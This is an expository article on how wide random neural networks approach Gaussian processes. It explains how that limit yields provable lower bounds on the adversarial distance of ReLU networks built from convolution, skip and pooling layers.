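# Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks and Adversarial Robustness

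## Random networks, Gaussian processes and adversarial perturbations

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds adjustable constants called biases, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Training nearly always starts from random weights and biases and adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. A random network is one that still has its random starting values. As the width of its hidden layers, those between input and output, grows without bound, its behaviour approaches that of a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Mathematicians can derive many properties of Gaussian processes by hand, including some that nobody can derive for a particular large network.

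Adversarial robustness concerns how much an input must change before a classifier labels it differently. The infinite-width limit lets researchers prove results about that amount for many network architectures at once.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted a photograph's pixels by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. People cannot see the difference, but the image classifier GoogLeNet gave the shifted photograph a different label. A change like this is an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is an adversarial example.

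The size of a perturbation is usually measured with an ℓp norm. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is its largest absolute entry. For example, a 32×32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so its input dimension n is 3,072. Adding 0.01 to every number is a perturbation of ℓ1 size 30.7, ℓ2 size 0.55 and ℓ∞ size 0.01. Adding 0.55 to a single number is a perturbation of size 0.55 in all three norms. The two perturbations have the same ℓ2 size but very different ℓ1 and ℓ∞ sizes, so a claim about robustness is hard to interpret unless the norm is specified.

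A network that classifies inputs into two classes can output a single number f(x) whose sign is the label. The inputs where the sign changes form the decision boundary, and the adversarial distance of an input x is its distance to that boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, defined an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the label, so its length is the adversarial distance. They reported this length as a fraction of the length of x. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, used a looser definition that includes any change that flips the sign and is much shorter than x.

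Neither definition refers to the correct label, so both apply to a random network, which has no correct labels. Such a network has not been trained on any data, and its division of the inputs into positive and negative is arbitrary. An adversarial example for it is therefore only a nearby input with a different label.

Four kinds of layer recur throughout the theory:

- In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer. The width m is the number of neurons.
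- In a convolutional layer, the output at each pixel depends only on a small patch of pixels around it, and the same weights apply at every position. The layer produces several such images in parallel, its channels, and the width is the number of channels.
- A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer to the output of a later one.
- Pooling merges each block of neighbouring pixels into one by averaging or summing them, separately in each channel, so the image shrinks.

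The nonlinear function in most of what follows is the ReLU, relu(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

### Why a wide random layer gives a Gaussian output

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and no biases:

f(x) = a₁ relu(w₁·x) + a₂ relu(w₂·x) + … + aₘ relu(wₘ·x)

Each wᵢ is a vector of n weights. We draw all the weights independently from Gaussians with mean 0. The variance is 1/n for each entry of wᵢ and 2/m for each output weight aᵢ. We then fix an input x and study how f(x) varies from one draw of the weights to the next.

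The output is a sum of m independent terms with the same distribution. Each term has mean zero because aᵢ does. The dot product wᵢ·x is Gaussian with mean zero and variance ‖x‖²/n. The ReLU sets its negative values to zero, so the average of relu(wᵢ·x)² is half that variance, ‖x‖²/(2n). Multiplying by 2/m gives each term a variance of ‖x‖²/(nm). The m terms together have variance ‖x‖²/n, which doesn't depend on m. The central limit theorem therefore implies that the output's distribution approaches a Gaussian as m grows.

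The argument depends on how the variance of the output weights scales with the layer's width m. A variance proportional to 1/m keeps f(x) finite and random in the limit. If the variance were fixed, the typical size of f(x) would grow like √m, and if it shrank like 1/m², f(x) would go to zero. The extra factor of 2 compensates for the ReLU setting negative inputs to zero. *Better NTK Conditioning* (2023) uses the same factor and shows that, in the wide limit, each layer then preserves the length of its input.

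The same reasoning applies to several inputs at once. For two inputs x and y, the pair (f(x), f(y)) is a sum of m independent random pairs, so by the central limit theorem for vectors it becomes jointly Gaussian as m grows. The outputs at any finite list of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, which is the defining property of a Gaussian process.

In a deeper network, two neurons in the second hidden layer receive the same outputs from the first, so at finite width they are not independent, and the central limit theorem does not apply directly. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, handles this by first holding the earlier layer fixed. Given that layer, the neurons in the next one are independent sums and so nearly Gaussian, with a variance that is an average over the neurons of the earlier layer. That average is itself random, and it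 is the only source of dependence between the neurons. As the earlier layer widens, the average converges to its expected value and the neurons become independent. Hanin's result allows any weight distribution with mean zero, the right variance and finite higher moments, but it requires Gaussian biases because each neuron has a single bias term, which is not averaged with others.

Radford Neal proved in the 1990s that a random network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as the layer widens. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to deep networks by widening one layer after another. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proved it for layers that widen together. How fast and in what sense a network converges are separate questions.

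### The kernel

A Gaussian process with mean zero has only one thing left to specify, the covariance of its values at each pair of inputs. This is the kernel,

K(x, y) = E[f(x) f(y)],

where the average runs over draws of the weights. K(x, x) is the variance of the output at x. Everything else about the random function follows from K, including how far its decision boundary tends to lie from a given input.

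For the one-layer ReLU network above, the average has a closed form. It depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle θ between them:

K(x, y) = (‖x‖ ‖y‖ / n) Ψ(cos θ), with Ψ(t) = [√(1 − t²) + (π − arccos t) t] / π

This is the arc-cosine kernel, up to a constant. Suppose both inputs have length √n, so that the output has variance 1 at each, and the angle between them is 60°. Then t = 0.5, the square root is 0.866, and the second term is (π − π/3) × 0.5 = 1.047. Their sum divided by π is 0.609, which is the correlation between the two outputs. At 90° the correlation is 1/π, or 0.318. It falls to zero only at 180°, when no hidden neuron is active for both inputs.

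Two Gaussian outputs with mean zero and correlation ρ have opposite signs, and so give different labels, with probability arccos(ρ)/π. For inputs 60° apart, this probability is about 29% with the ReLU layer and one third with a random linear function, whose correlation is cos θ. The ReLU layer therefore makes distant inputs somewhat more alike.

The difference nearly vanishes for inputs that are close together. With θ in radians, Ψ(cos θ) is approximately 1 − θ²/2 + θ³/(3π) and cos θ is approximately 1 − θ²/2, so the two agree to second order. The output of a wide random ReLU layer therefore typically changes about as much between two given nearby inputs as that of a random linear function.

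This is encouraging, but it settles nothing about adversarial examples. The kernel compares two inputs fixed in advance, while an adversary examines the finished network and searches all directions around x, in 3,072 dimensions, for the worst one. For a linear function, at least, the worst direction is known exactly.

### The benchmark: a random linear classifier

Let f(x) = w·x, with the entries of w independent Gaussians. The decision boundary is the flat surface through the origin at right angles to w. The shortest way to reach it from x is to move straight along w, and the Euclidean distance is

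|w·x| / ‖w‖.

The direction of w is uniformly random, so this distance is the length of the projection of x onto a random line. In high dimension, that projection is close to Gaussian with standard deviation ‖x‖/√n, so the typical distance to the boundary is about ‖x‖/√n, a small fraction of ‖x‖.

If an image has n = 3,072 values, each uniform between 0 and 1, the mean square of each value is 1/3, so ‖x‖ is about √(3,072/3) = 32 and ‖x‖/√n is about 32/55.4 = 0.577. Half of all draws from a Gaussian lie within 0.674 standard deviations of zero, so the median distance to the boundary is about 0.674 × 0.577 = 0.39, or roughly 1.2% of ‖x‖.

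The median distance is around 1% of the input or less in the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms too. The ℓ∞ distance uses the same formula, with ‖w‖ replaced by the sum of the absolute weights. Its median is near 0.009, so shifting every pixel value by a little over two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image is enough to flip the label. In ℓ1, the best attack changes only the pixel value with the largest weight. The median distance is then about 6, ignoring the limits on pixel values, while the image itself has an ℓ1 norm of about 1,536.

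Random noise is much less effective than an attack at pushing an image across the boundary. A random direction is almost perpendicular to w, so a step in that direction typically changes the distance to the boundary by only about 1/55 of the step's length. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary, and in the other half, covering the median distance of 0.39 would typically take a step of about 22, two thirds of the length of the image vector. A classifier can therefore withstand large amounts of random noise even when the boundary is very close to the image.

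The distance also varies around its median, and for one draw of w in ten, the boundary lies within 0.073 of x. No positive distance is safe for every draw, so any guarantee for random networks must allow some probability of failure. This probability is over random weights for a fixed input, but once the weights are drawn, some inputs always lie exactly on the boundary.

The average adversarial perturbation of a trained image classifier is sometimes close to that of a random linear classifier with the same input dimension. In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured average perturbations of 2.3% and 3.0% of the input's length for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs. The average for a random linear classifier at that dimension is 1.4%, slightly higher than the median. For GoogLeNet, whose inputs have about 150,000 numbers, they measured 0.19%, and the linear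 figure is 0.21%. The match is poor on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, where they measured 11% and 20%, against 2.8% for the linear classifier. These comparisons are rough because the trained networks choose among ten or a thousand classes and the attack can miss the nearest boundary. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) compared random and trained networks of the same design and found that training did not change the order of magnitude of the distance to the nearest boundary.

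Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they behave too much like linear functions, and in high dimension many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. The opposing explanation at the time was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, with decision boundaries that twist close to every input. One can check which explanation holds for a random network because the distribution of its function is known.

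### Random, kernel-regime and feature-learning networks

The term "infinitely wide network" can refer to three different objects, and a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the others.

The calculations above are about the Gaussian process with kernel K, which is the infinite-width limit of an untrained, random network. Hanin gives two reasons to care about this limit: gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from a random network, and in some settings the network's statistical properties at the start largely determine what happens afterwards.

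Those settings make up the kernel regime. In a very wide network, training can fit the data while each weight moves only slightly, because many small changes add up. The output is then almost linear in the weight changes, though still nonlinear in the input. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains that training becomes equivalent to a kernel method, with the network acting as a fixed feature extractor. The kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output at another. It differs from K, the covariance of the outputs before training.

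In feature learning, the weights move enough to change the network's internal representations, and the tangent kernel changes with them. This can happen even at infinite width. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, within a broad family of ways to scale weights and learning rates, every stable and nontrivial choice leads to either a kernel limit or feature learning, but not both. Whether an infinitely wide network is in the kernel regime therefore depends on the scaling.

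According to *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026), the kernel regime has a complete account of training, generalisation and Bayesian inference, while feature learning has no comparable toolkit. Robustness theory has the same gap. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves its results in the kernel regime and leaves finite width and feature learning to future work.

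The next questions are which claims about robustness hold for every architecture and whether those claims survive training. De Palma and colleagues proved that random networks built from the four layer types keep their boundary at least about ‖x‖/√n away from an input x, up to logarithmic factors and a penalty for heavy pooling. This is the same scale as the linear benchmark. The question about training is harder, and no guarantee can cover every trained network. De Palma and colleagues point out that if the training set contains two nearly identical images with different labels, a network that fits both must have a boundary between them, regardless of its width or layers.

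## A lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary

To prove their guarantee, De Palma and colleagues first prove a theorem about Gaussian processes, then check that wide random networks produce Gaussian processes that satisfy its assumptions. For a Gaussian process φ with mean zero and kernel K, and an input x₀ with n entries, the theorem gives a radius around x₀ within which φ is unlikely to change sign. The sign of φ is the label, so a region around x₀ with no sign change contains no adversarial example for x₀.

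### The theorem

The distance from x₀ to the boundary depends on how large the output is at x₀ and how fast it changes nearby, and the theorem has a condition on each. It measures change with the kernel distance d, where

d(x, y)² = K(x, x) − 2K(x, y) + K(y, y).

The right-hand side is the average of (φ(x) − φ(y))², so d(x, y) is the typical difference between the outputs at x and y. The theorem requires positive constants C and M such that, for all inputs x and y,

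- √K(x, x) ≥ C‖x‖₂ (the size condition), and
- d(x, y) ≤ MC‖x − y‖₂ (the smoothness condition).

C only sets the units, since doubling φ doubles C but changes neither the labels nor M. The constant that matters is M, which limits how fast the output can vary relative to its size. M can't be below 1, because the size condition forces the typical output to grow at a rate of at least C far from the origin.

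A random linear function w·x meets both conditions with equality and M = 1. The one-layer ReLU network of the previous section also has M = 1, because Ψ(t) is never less than t. De Palma and colleagues verify the conditions for convolutional layers, skip connections and pooling, and only pooling raises M above 1. Some networks don't meet the conditions, such as those whose activation is a step function that jumps from −1 to 1. For these networks, the typical difference between the outputs at two nearby inputs grows like the square root of the distance between the inputs, so no value of M is large enough.

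Under the two conditions, the theorem gives two guarantees for any failure probability δ between 0 and 1.

**The ball.** With probability at least 1 − δ, φ has no zero within ℓ1 distance r of x₀, where

r = δ√π ‖x₀‖₂ / (M [12√(ln 4n) + 8 ln n √(ln 2n) + 2√π]).

**The segment.** Fix a direction v of Euclidean length 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, φ has no zero on the straight segment from x₀ to x₀ + rv, where

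r = πδ‖x₀‖₂ / (2M + π).

The result for the ball applies to an adversary who inspects the finished network and then picks the worst perturbation, while the result for the segment applies when the direction is chosen before seeing the network, as with random noise. If the entries of x₀ stay about the same size as n grows, ‖x₀‖₂ grows like √n, and so do both radii, apart from the logarithms in the formula for the ball.

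### Proof for the ball

The proof starts by fixing the output at x₀. By symmetry, we can take it to be a positive number φ₀. Given this value, φ is still a Gaussian process, and it splits into a predictable part and a fluctuation:

φ(x) = φ₀ K(x, x₀)/K(x₀, x₀) + g(x).

The predictable part equals φ₀ at x₀ and changes slowly as x moves away from x₀. The fluctuation g has mean zero and vanishes at x₀. The sign can change at x only if g cancels the predictable part.

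Two quantities control how likely this is. Let σ₀ = √K(x₀, x₀), the standard deviation of the output at x₀ before we fixed it, and let s = MCr. By the smoothness condition, the standard deviation of g is at most s everywhere in the ball, and the predictable part is at least φ₀(1 − s/σ₀). By the size condition, s/σ₀ is at most Mr/‖x₀‖₂, which is small when r is small compared with ‖x₀‖₂.

A sign change at any one given point of a small ball is therefore very unlikely. But the ball contains infinitely many points, and the adversary gets to choose among them, so the proof has to control the largest fluctuation anywhere in the ball. It does this with the Borell–TIS inequality. If G is the expected maximum of g over the ball, then

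P(max g ≥ G + t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2s²)) for every t > 0.

So the maximum over the whole ball is about as concentrated around its average as a single Gaussian with standard deviation s. The number of points affects G but not the spread around it. Since g and −g have the same distribution, the inequality also covers downward fluctuations.

To bound G, the proof uses Dudley's theorem. Let N(ε) be the number of Euclidean balls of radius ε that it takes to cover the ℓ1 ball of radius 1. Then

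G ≤ 8√2 s ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε,

where ε runs from zero to infinity. The idea is to approximate the points of the ball by a coarse finite set of centres, then by a finer set, and so on. The maximum of N Gaussians with standard deviation ε is on average no more than ε√(2 ln N), so each refinement adds a limited amount to the expected maximum. The integral adds up these amounts over all scales.

The ℓ1 ball is easy to cover because its points have few large entries. We round every entry of a point towards zero to a multiple of 1/m, where m is a whole number of at least 1/ε². Each entry changes by at most 1/m and by no more than its own size, so the squared Euclidean error is at most 1/m times the sum of the absolute entries. That sum is at most 1, so the error is at most ε. A rounded point consists of at most m units of size 1/m spread over n entries, each with a sign, so there are roughly (2n)^m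 rounded points.

With m close to 1/ε², this gives the bound N(ε) ≤ (2n)^(1/ε²), which De Palma and colleagues use for ε between 1/√n and 1. At n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, it is 6,144 to the power 100. The standard bound for covering a Euclidean ball, (1 + 2/ε)^n, would give 21 to the power 3,072. That bound is the better one only when ε is below 1/√n, and the proof uses it there. For ε of 1 or more, a single ball is enough. The integral then comes to at most

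aₙ = ¾√(ln 4n) + ½ ln n √(ln 2n).

One line of the published calculation treats a sum under a square root as a product. Correcting it changes the radius in the example below by less than 1%.

The last step averages over the output at x₀, which is Gaussian with standard deviation σ₀. If the output is smaller than roughly G, the proof gives up and counts the case as a failure. The probability of so small an output is at most about √(2/π) G/σ₀. If the output is larger, the Borell–TIS inequality applies, and these cases together contribute at most about s/σ₀. With the slow decline of the predictable part included, the total is

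P(sign change in the ball) ≤ (√(2/π) G + s) / (σ₀ − s).

Inserting the bound on G and solving for r gives the theorem. The radius is proportional to δ because failures come mostly from networks whose output at x₀ is close to zero. Making failure ten times less likely requires a radius ten times smaller.

*Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (2018) had already combined the Borell–TIS inequality with Dudley's integral. It computes the constants with an algorithm for particular kernels, including a ReLU kernel, whereas De Palma and colleagues derive one explicit formula for every kernel that satisfies their two conditions.

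### Proof for the segment

Along a segment, φ is a random function of one variable, and there is a direct way to count its zeros. We divide φ by its standard deviation at each point, which leaves the zeros where they are and gives a process f(t) with variance 1. Rice's formula states that the expected number of zeros is

(1/π) ∫ √(E[f′(t)²]) dt,

with t running from 0 to r. The faster the normalised function typically moves, the more often it crosses zero.

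The smoothness condition limits the typical rate of change of φ to MC, and the size condition keeps its standard deviation above C(‖x₀‖₂ − r) on the segment. The typical rate of change of f is therefore at most 2M/(‖x₀‖₂ − r), where the factor of 2 allows for the changing divisor. The expected number of zeros is then at most

2Mr / (π(‖x₀‖₂ − r)).

The probability of at least one zero is at most the expected number of zeros, so setting the expected number equal to δ bounds the probability by δ. The dimension n enters the argument only through ‖x₀‖₂, because the process has one variable regardless of how many entries the input has.

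A generalisation called the Kac–Rice formula gives the expected size of the whole zero set, not only its crossings with a line. *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to infinitely wide random networks with sufficiently smooth activations, for inputs on a sphere. The result depends on the function that describes how one layer changes the correlation between two inputs, specifically on its slope at correlation 1. As depth increases, the expected size of the boundary stays constant if this slope is 1 and grows exponentially if it is greater than 1. A smoothness condition with a moderate M stops the output's rate of variation from growing exponentially in this way.

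### Other norms, and the numbers for a small image

The guarantee for ℓ1 implies one for every other ℓp norm. A perturbation of ℓp size r has an ℓ1 size of at most n^(1−1/p) r, so dividing the ℓ1 radius by n^(1−1/p) gives a safe ℓp radius. If the entries of the input have ordinary size and M stays fixed, the adversarial distance is, up to logarithmic factors, at least of order

- √n in ℓ1, for an input whose own ℓ1 norm is of order n,
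- a constant in ℓ2, for an input whose norm is of order √n, and
- 1/√n in ℓ∞, for an input whose norm is of order 1.

In each case, the adversary must change the input by at least about 1/√n of its norm. The random linear classifier has the same scaling.

The actual radii are much less impressive. Take a 32×32 colour image with n = 3,072 and ‖x₀‖₂ = 32, a network with M = 1, and a failure probability of 0.1. The three terms in the square brackets are 36.8, 189.7 and 3.5, which add up to 230. The ℓ1 radius is therefore

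0.1 × 1.772 × 32 / 230 ≈ 0.025.

The ℓ1 norm of the image is about 1,536. A total change of 0.025 amounts to moving six of the 3,072 values by one 8-bit step each. The safe ℓ∞ radius is about 0.000008, or one five-hundredth of a step. De Palma and colleagues needed far larger perturbations when they attacked random networks.

The segment gives a better bound, with a length of 0.1 × π × 32 / (2 + π) ≈ 1.96, or 6% of the distance from the image to the origin. The proof supports a length of 4.3, but the theorem replaces δ with 1 in the denominator to keep the formula simple. For a random linear classifier, the exact length in the least favourable direction is about 9.9. The guarantee for a fixed direction is therefore within a factor of about five of the best possible value under these conditions, while the guarantee for the ball is clearly too pessimistic.

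### Why the ball's radius is so small

De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that the constant isn't sharp and attribute this to Dudley's theorem and the covering number. With the numbers above, their proof bounds the expected maximum G by 160s. The Sudakov–Fernique comparison inequality lowers this bound to 4.2s. The function g varies no faster than a linear function with random Gaussian coefficients and slope MC, so the inequality implies that g's expected maximum is no larger than the linear function's. On an ℓ1 ball, a linear function is largest at a corner, so its maximum is the radius times the largest absolute coefficient. The largest absolute value among n standard Gaussians is on average at most √(2 ln 2n), which is 4.2 for n = 3,072.

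Dudley's integral misses this because it adds contributions from every scale. Each halving of ε between 1 and 1/√n adds the same amount, as if the worst case occurred at every scale at once, so the sum is too large by a factor of order ln n. Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Gaussian Width of Convex Sets via Integral Decompositions*, use the ℓ1 ball as one of two examples where Dudley's integral is inaccurate, and obtain sharp estimates for the ball by other methods.

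The rest of the proof works unchanged with the better bound on G. The table compares the resulting radii with those of the published theorem, at a failure probability of 0.1. The last column gives the value that the distance to the boundary of a random linear classifier exceeds in 90% of draws.

| Norm | Size of the image | Radius from the published theorem | Radius with the comparison inequality | Random linear classifier |
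|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1,536 | 0.025 | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| ℓ2 | 32 | 0.00044 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.000008 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |

A random linear function satisfies both conditions with M = 1, so no theorem based on these conditions alone can guarantee larger radii than those in the last column. The sharpened radii nearly reach this limit in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and come within a factor of two of it in ℓ1. The published constant is close to useless in practice because of one step in the proof, which can be replaced.

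Even before any such repair, the scaling ruled out the idea that strong nonlinearity brings the decision boundary of a random ReLU network of any fixed depth much closer to a given input than 1/√n of its norm. Since C cancels, the radius doesn't depend on the variances of the weights and biases. The logarithms noticeably slow the radius's growth at realistic sizes. From a 32×32 colour image to a 224×224 one, √n grows sevenfold, but the published ℓ1 radius rises only from 0.025 to 0.10.

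### The earlier result on bit strings

The square-root scaling first appeared in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018), in a simpler setting where inputs are strings of n bits, each equal to −1 or 1. The paper measures distance by the number of flipped bits (the Hamming distance). Only finitely many strings lie at a given distance, so counting them can replace the Borell–TIS inequality and Dudley's theorem.

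Suppose the output at x is z standard deviations from zero. For a wide random network, flipping h given bits changes the label with a probability of roughly exp(−nz²/(8F′h)), where F′ describes how quickly the outputs at neighbouring strings lose their correlation. For ReLU networks, F′ is at most 1. There are about exp(½h ln n) ways to choose the h bits when h is near √n. The expected number of differently labelled strings at distance h is the product of these two quantities. It changes from nearly zero to enormous where the exponents balance, at

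h = (|z| / (2√F′)) √(n / ln n).

Averaging over z gives a distance of √(n/(2πF′ ln n)), which for ReLU networks is at least √(n/(2π ln n)). For a 3,072-bit input, this lower bound is 7.8 flips. Each flip changes an entry by 2, so the ℓ1 distance is about 16, compared with an ℓ1 norm of 3,072 for the input. The published ball theorem gives a radius of 0.04 for the same input, which is less than one flip.

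The counting argument proves the lower bound because a network is unlikely to have any differently labelled strings at a distance where their expected number is close to zero. It doesn't prove that most networks have one just beyond h, because a few unusual networks could account for a large expected number.

Simulations in the 2018 paper support the formula as an estimate of the actual distance. De Palma and colleagues drew 1,000 random networks with two hidden layers for each input size and flipped the most influential bit at each step until the label changed. The average distance was 0.405 √(n/ln n), and the predicted coefficient is 0.399. An exhaustive search on strings of up to 150 bits gave similar distances. At 50 bits, a single flip changed the label in 45% of cases.

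Random flips were far less effective. The paper proves that the average number needed to change the label is at least proportional to n, and in the simulations it was about n/3. If every string instead had an independent random label, the nearest differently labelled string would typically be one flip away, and random flips would change the label after two flips on average.

They also trained 400 networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, with each image reduced to 784 black or white pixels. For random strings, the average distance to the trained networks' boundary stayed close to the predicted 4.33 flips. For real digits, the boundary was farther away on average, but not for misclassified images. In a further set of 20 networks, correctly classified test images were 10.5 flips from the boundary on average, and misclassified ones were 2.3 flips away, closer than random strings.

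These results depend on the activation. For tanh, according to the 2018 paper, some choices of variances make F′ grow exponentially with depth. The distance then still scales as √(n/ln n), but with an exponentially small constant. Step activations are worse in deep networks, where even random noise can be enough to change the label. *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist, 2023) analyses random networks with n inputs, n step-activated neurons per layer and no biases. Flipping a small fraction of the input bits at random rarely changes the label if the depth stays bounded as n grows, but if the depth grows without bound, the labels before and after the flips become almost uncorrelated.

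### Which networks and inputs the probability covers

De Palma and colleagues' theorem applies to an input x₀ chosen before the network is drawn at random. A failure probability of 0.1 means that, for this one input, at most a tenth of networks have a boundary inside the ball. The theorem does not cover an input that someone selects after seeing the network.

We can still get a statement about most inputs of one network. Suppose we draw images from any distribution, independently of the weights, and scale each radius with the length of the image. If the failure probability is 0.01 for each image, then on average over networks, at most 1% of images have the boundary within their radius. By Markov's inequality, at most one network in ten can have more than 10% of such images. A lower failure probability requires a smaller radius. At 0.01, the published ℓ1 radius in the example is 0.0025. Jonasson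 and colleagues similarly relate averages over networks to single networks for random noise. They call a probability "annealed" if it averages over networks and "quenched" if it holds for a single drawn network, and prove that stability in one sense is equivalent to stability in the other.

A bound for all inputs at once requires the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the output changes anywhere. The label of x changes only if the output moves by at least |φ(x)|, so the distance to the boundary is at least |φ(x)| divided by this constant. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, determined the size of the Lipschitz constant for fully connected networks without biases whose width is finite but large compared with n and the depth. For a typical output, their result gives a lower bound of constant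 order in ℓ2 and of order 1/√n in ℓ∞, apart from a factor that grows very slowly with depth. Both agree with the scaling for a single input.

The two approaches give different bounds in ℓ1, where the relevant rate is the largest entry of the gradient. At a fixed input, this entry is only of order √(ln n), but Dirksen and colleagues show that it reaches order √n somewhere in the input space. Dividing by the Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees only an ℓ1 distance of constant order, so this method doesn't extend the √n guarantee for one fixed input to all inputs.

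The theorem also bounds the distance only from below. For example, the function b + w·x, where b is a random bias, satisfies both conditions with M = 1 whatever the variance of b, and we can move the boundary as far from x₀ as we like by making that variance large. The two conditions therefore don't guarantee that an adversarial example exists nearby. Proofs that one exists need further assumptions about the network.

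## How the bound passes through convolution, skip connections and pooling

The guarantees for the ball and the segment apply to any Gaussian process that meets the size and smoothness conditions, and their radii shrink as M grows. To use them for a network, we need the value of M for its kernel. De Palma and colleagues avoid a separate calculation for each architecture by working through the network one layer at a time. They show that if a layer's output meets the two conditions, so does the output of the next layer, and they track how C and M change. For random ReLU networks built from convolutional, fully connected, skip and pooling layers, the result in the infinite-width limit is

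M = √(N₀ / N_f).

N₀ is the number of pixel positions in the input image. Colour channels don't count as separate positions, so N₀ is 1,024 for a 32×32 image. N_f is the number of positions left just before flattening, which puts all the remaining values into a single vector for a fully connected layer. Without pooling, N_f equals N₀ and M is 1, however deep the network is.

### One limit theorem for many architectures

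The proof starts from the kernel of the whole network. Until 2019, each new architecture needed its own proof that wide random networks become Gaussian processes. Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, replaced these with a single theorem about a small programming language called Netsor. A program in this language, a type of tensor program, describes a network's calculation line by line. Each line does one of three things:

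- multiply a vector by a random Gaussian matrix,
- add vectors with fixed coefficients, or
- apply a function entry by entry to one or more vectors.

These operations are enough for most standard layers. A 3×3 convolution, for example, is a sum of nine matrix products, one for each place in the patch, and it uses the same nine matrices at every position of the image.

Let g₁, …, g_k be all the vectors that the first two operations produce, each with m entries. By Yang's master theorem, for large m the tuples (g₁ᵢ, …, g_kᵢ) behave like m independent draws of a single Gaussian vector Z. More precisely, for any suitable function ψ, the average of ψ(g₁ᵢ, …, g_kᵢ) over i converges to E[ψ(Z)] with probability 1 as m grows. The function ψ and the activations needn't be continuous, and they can grow faster than an exponential, as long as they stay below exp(c‖z‖^(2−ε) + c′) for some positive constants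 c, c′ and ε.

A few rules determine the covariance of Z. Vectors produced by different random matrices have zero covariance. The covariance of Wh and Wh′, which share the matrix W, is a constant times the average product of the corresponding entries of h and h′. The covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances between their terms. Applying these rules from the first line of the program to the last gives the kernel of the output.

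For images, the recursion has to keep track of positions. Let K_αβ(x, y) be the covariance between a channel's value at position α for input x and its value at position β for input y. In the limit, all channels of a layer have the same kernel and are independent of each other. De Palma and colleagues apply the size and smoothness conditions to the sum over positions,

K(x, y) = Σ K_αα(x, y),

and define the kernel distance d from this sum as before.

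### What each layer does to C and M

**The first convolution.** Suppose the patch has p positions, the image has c channels, and the weights have variance σ²/c. If the image wraps around at its edges, every pixel appears in exactly p patches, so

K(x, y) = (a constant from the biases) + (pσ²/c) x·y.

The biases cancel in d and can only increase the variance, so both conditions hold with C = σ√(p/c) and M = 1, as for a random linear function.

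**A ReLU followed by a convolution.** From here on, σ² is the weight variance multiplied by the number of channels in the previous layer. The new kernel is

K′_αβ(x, y) = σ_b² + (σ²/2) Σ √(K_α′α′(x, x) K_β′β′(y, y)) Ψ(ρ).

Here σ_b² is the bias variance, the sum runs over the p matching pairs of positions α′ and β′ in the patches around α and β, and ρ is the correlation K_α′β′(x, y) / √(K_α′α′(x, x) K_β′β′(y, y)). Ψ is the same function as in the one-layer network.

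The function Ψ satisfies Ψ(t) ≥ t, with equality at t = 1. If t = cos θ, then Ψ(t) − t = (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π. This is zero at θ = 0, and its derivative, θ sin θ/π, is never negative between 0 and π. Because Ψ(1) = 1, the layer multiplies the summed variance K(x, x) by exactly pσ²/2, apart from the biases. It multiplies K(x, y) by at least as much because Ψ(t) ≥ t. The squared distance d² therefore grows by a factor of at most pσ²/2, so C is multiplied by σ√(p/2) and M doesn't change.

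The inequality for Ψ shows that the ReLU at least halves the average squared difference between two inputs. If we knew only that the ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, M could grow by √2 at every layer, to 1,024 after 20 layers, because the ReLU halves the average square of its input. We can also prove the bound on the squared difference directly. For two numbers u and v, let A = relu(u) − relu(v) and B = relu(−u) − relu(−v). Then u − v = A − B, and A and B never have the same sign, so (u − v)² ≥ A² + B². Gaussian values with mean zero are symmetric, so A² and B² have the same average, which is at most half the average of (u − v)².

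A skip connection adds the outputs of two layers. De Palma and colleagues require the later layer to be convolutional or fully connected, so that it has fresh random weights. By the rule for different matrices, its covariance with the earlier layer is then zero, so the two kernels add. If the two layers have constants C₁ and C₂ and the same M, the sum has C = √(C₁² + C₂²) and the same M.

Correlation between the two outputs would add cross terms. If those in the variance were non-negative, the size condition would still hold with √(C₁² + C₂²), but the distance could grow like C₁ + C₂. M could then rise by a factor of up to √2 at each skip connection.

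A pooling layer adds up the values in each block of s positions. The square of a sum of s numbers is at most s times the sum of their squares, so d² grows by a factor of at most s. The proof also needs non-negative covariances between positions, so that pooling doesn't reduce the variance. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances, so it is at least the sum of the variances if no covariance is negative. C then stays the same and M grows by a factor of at most √s, which is 2 for a 2×2 block.

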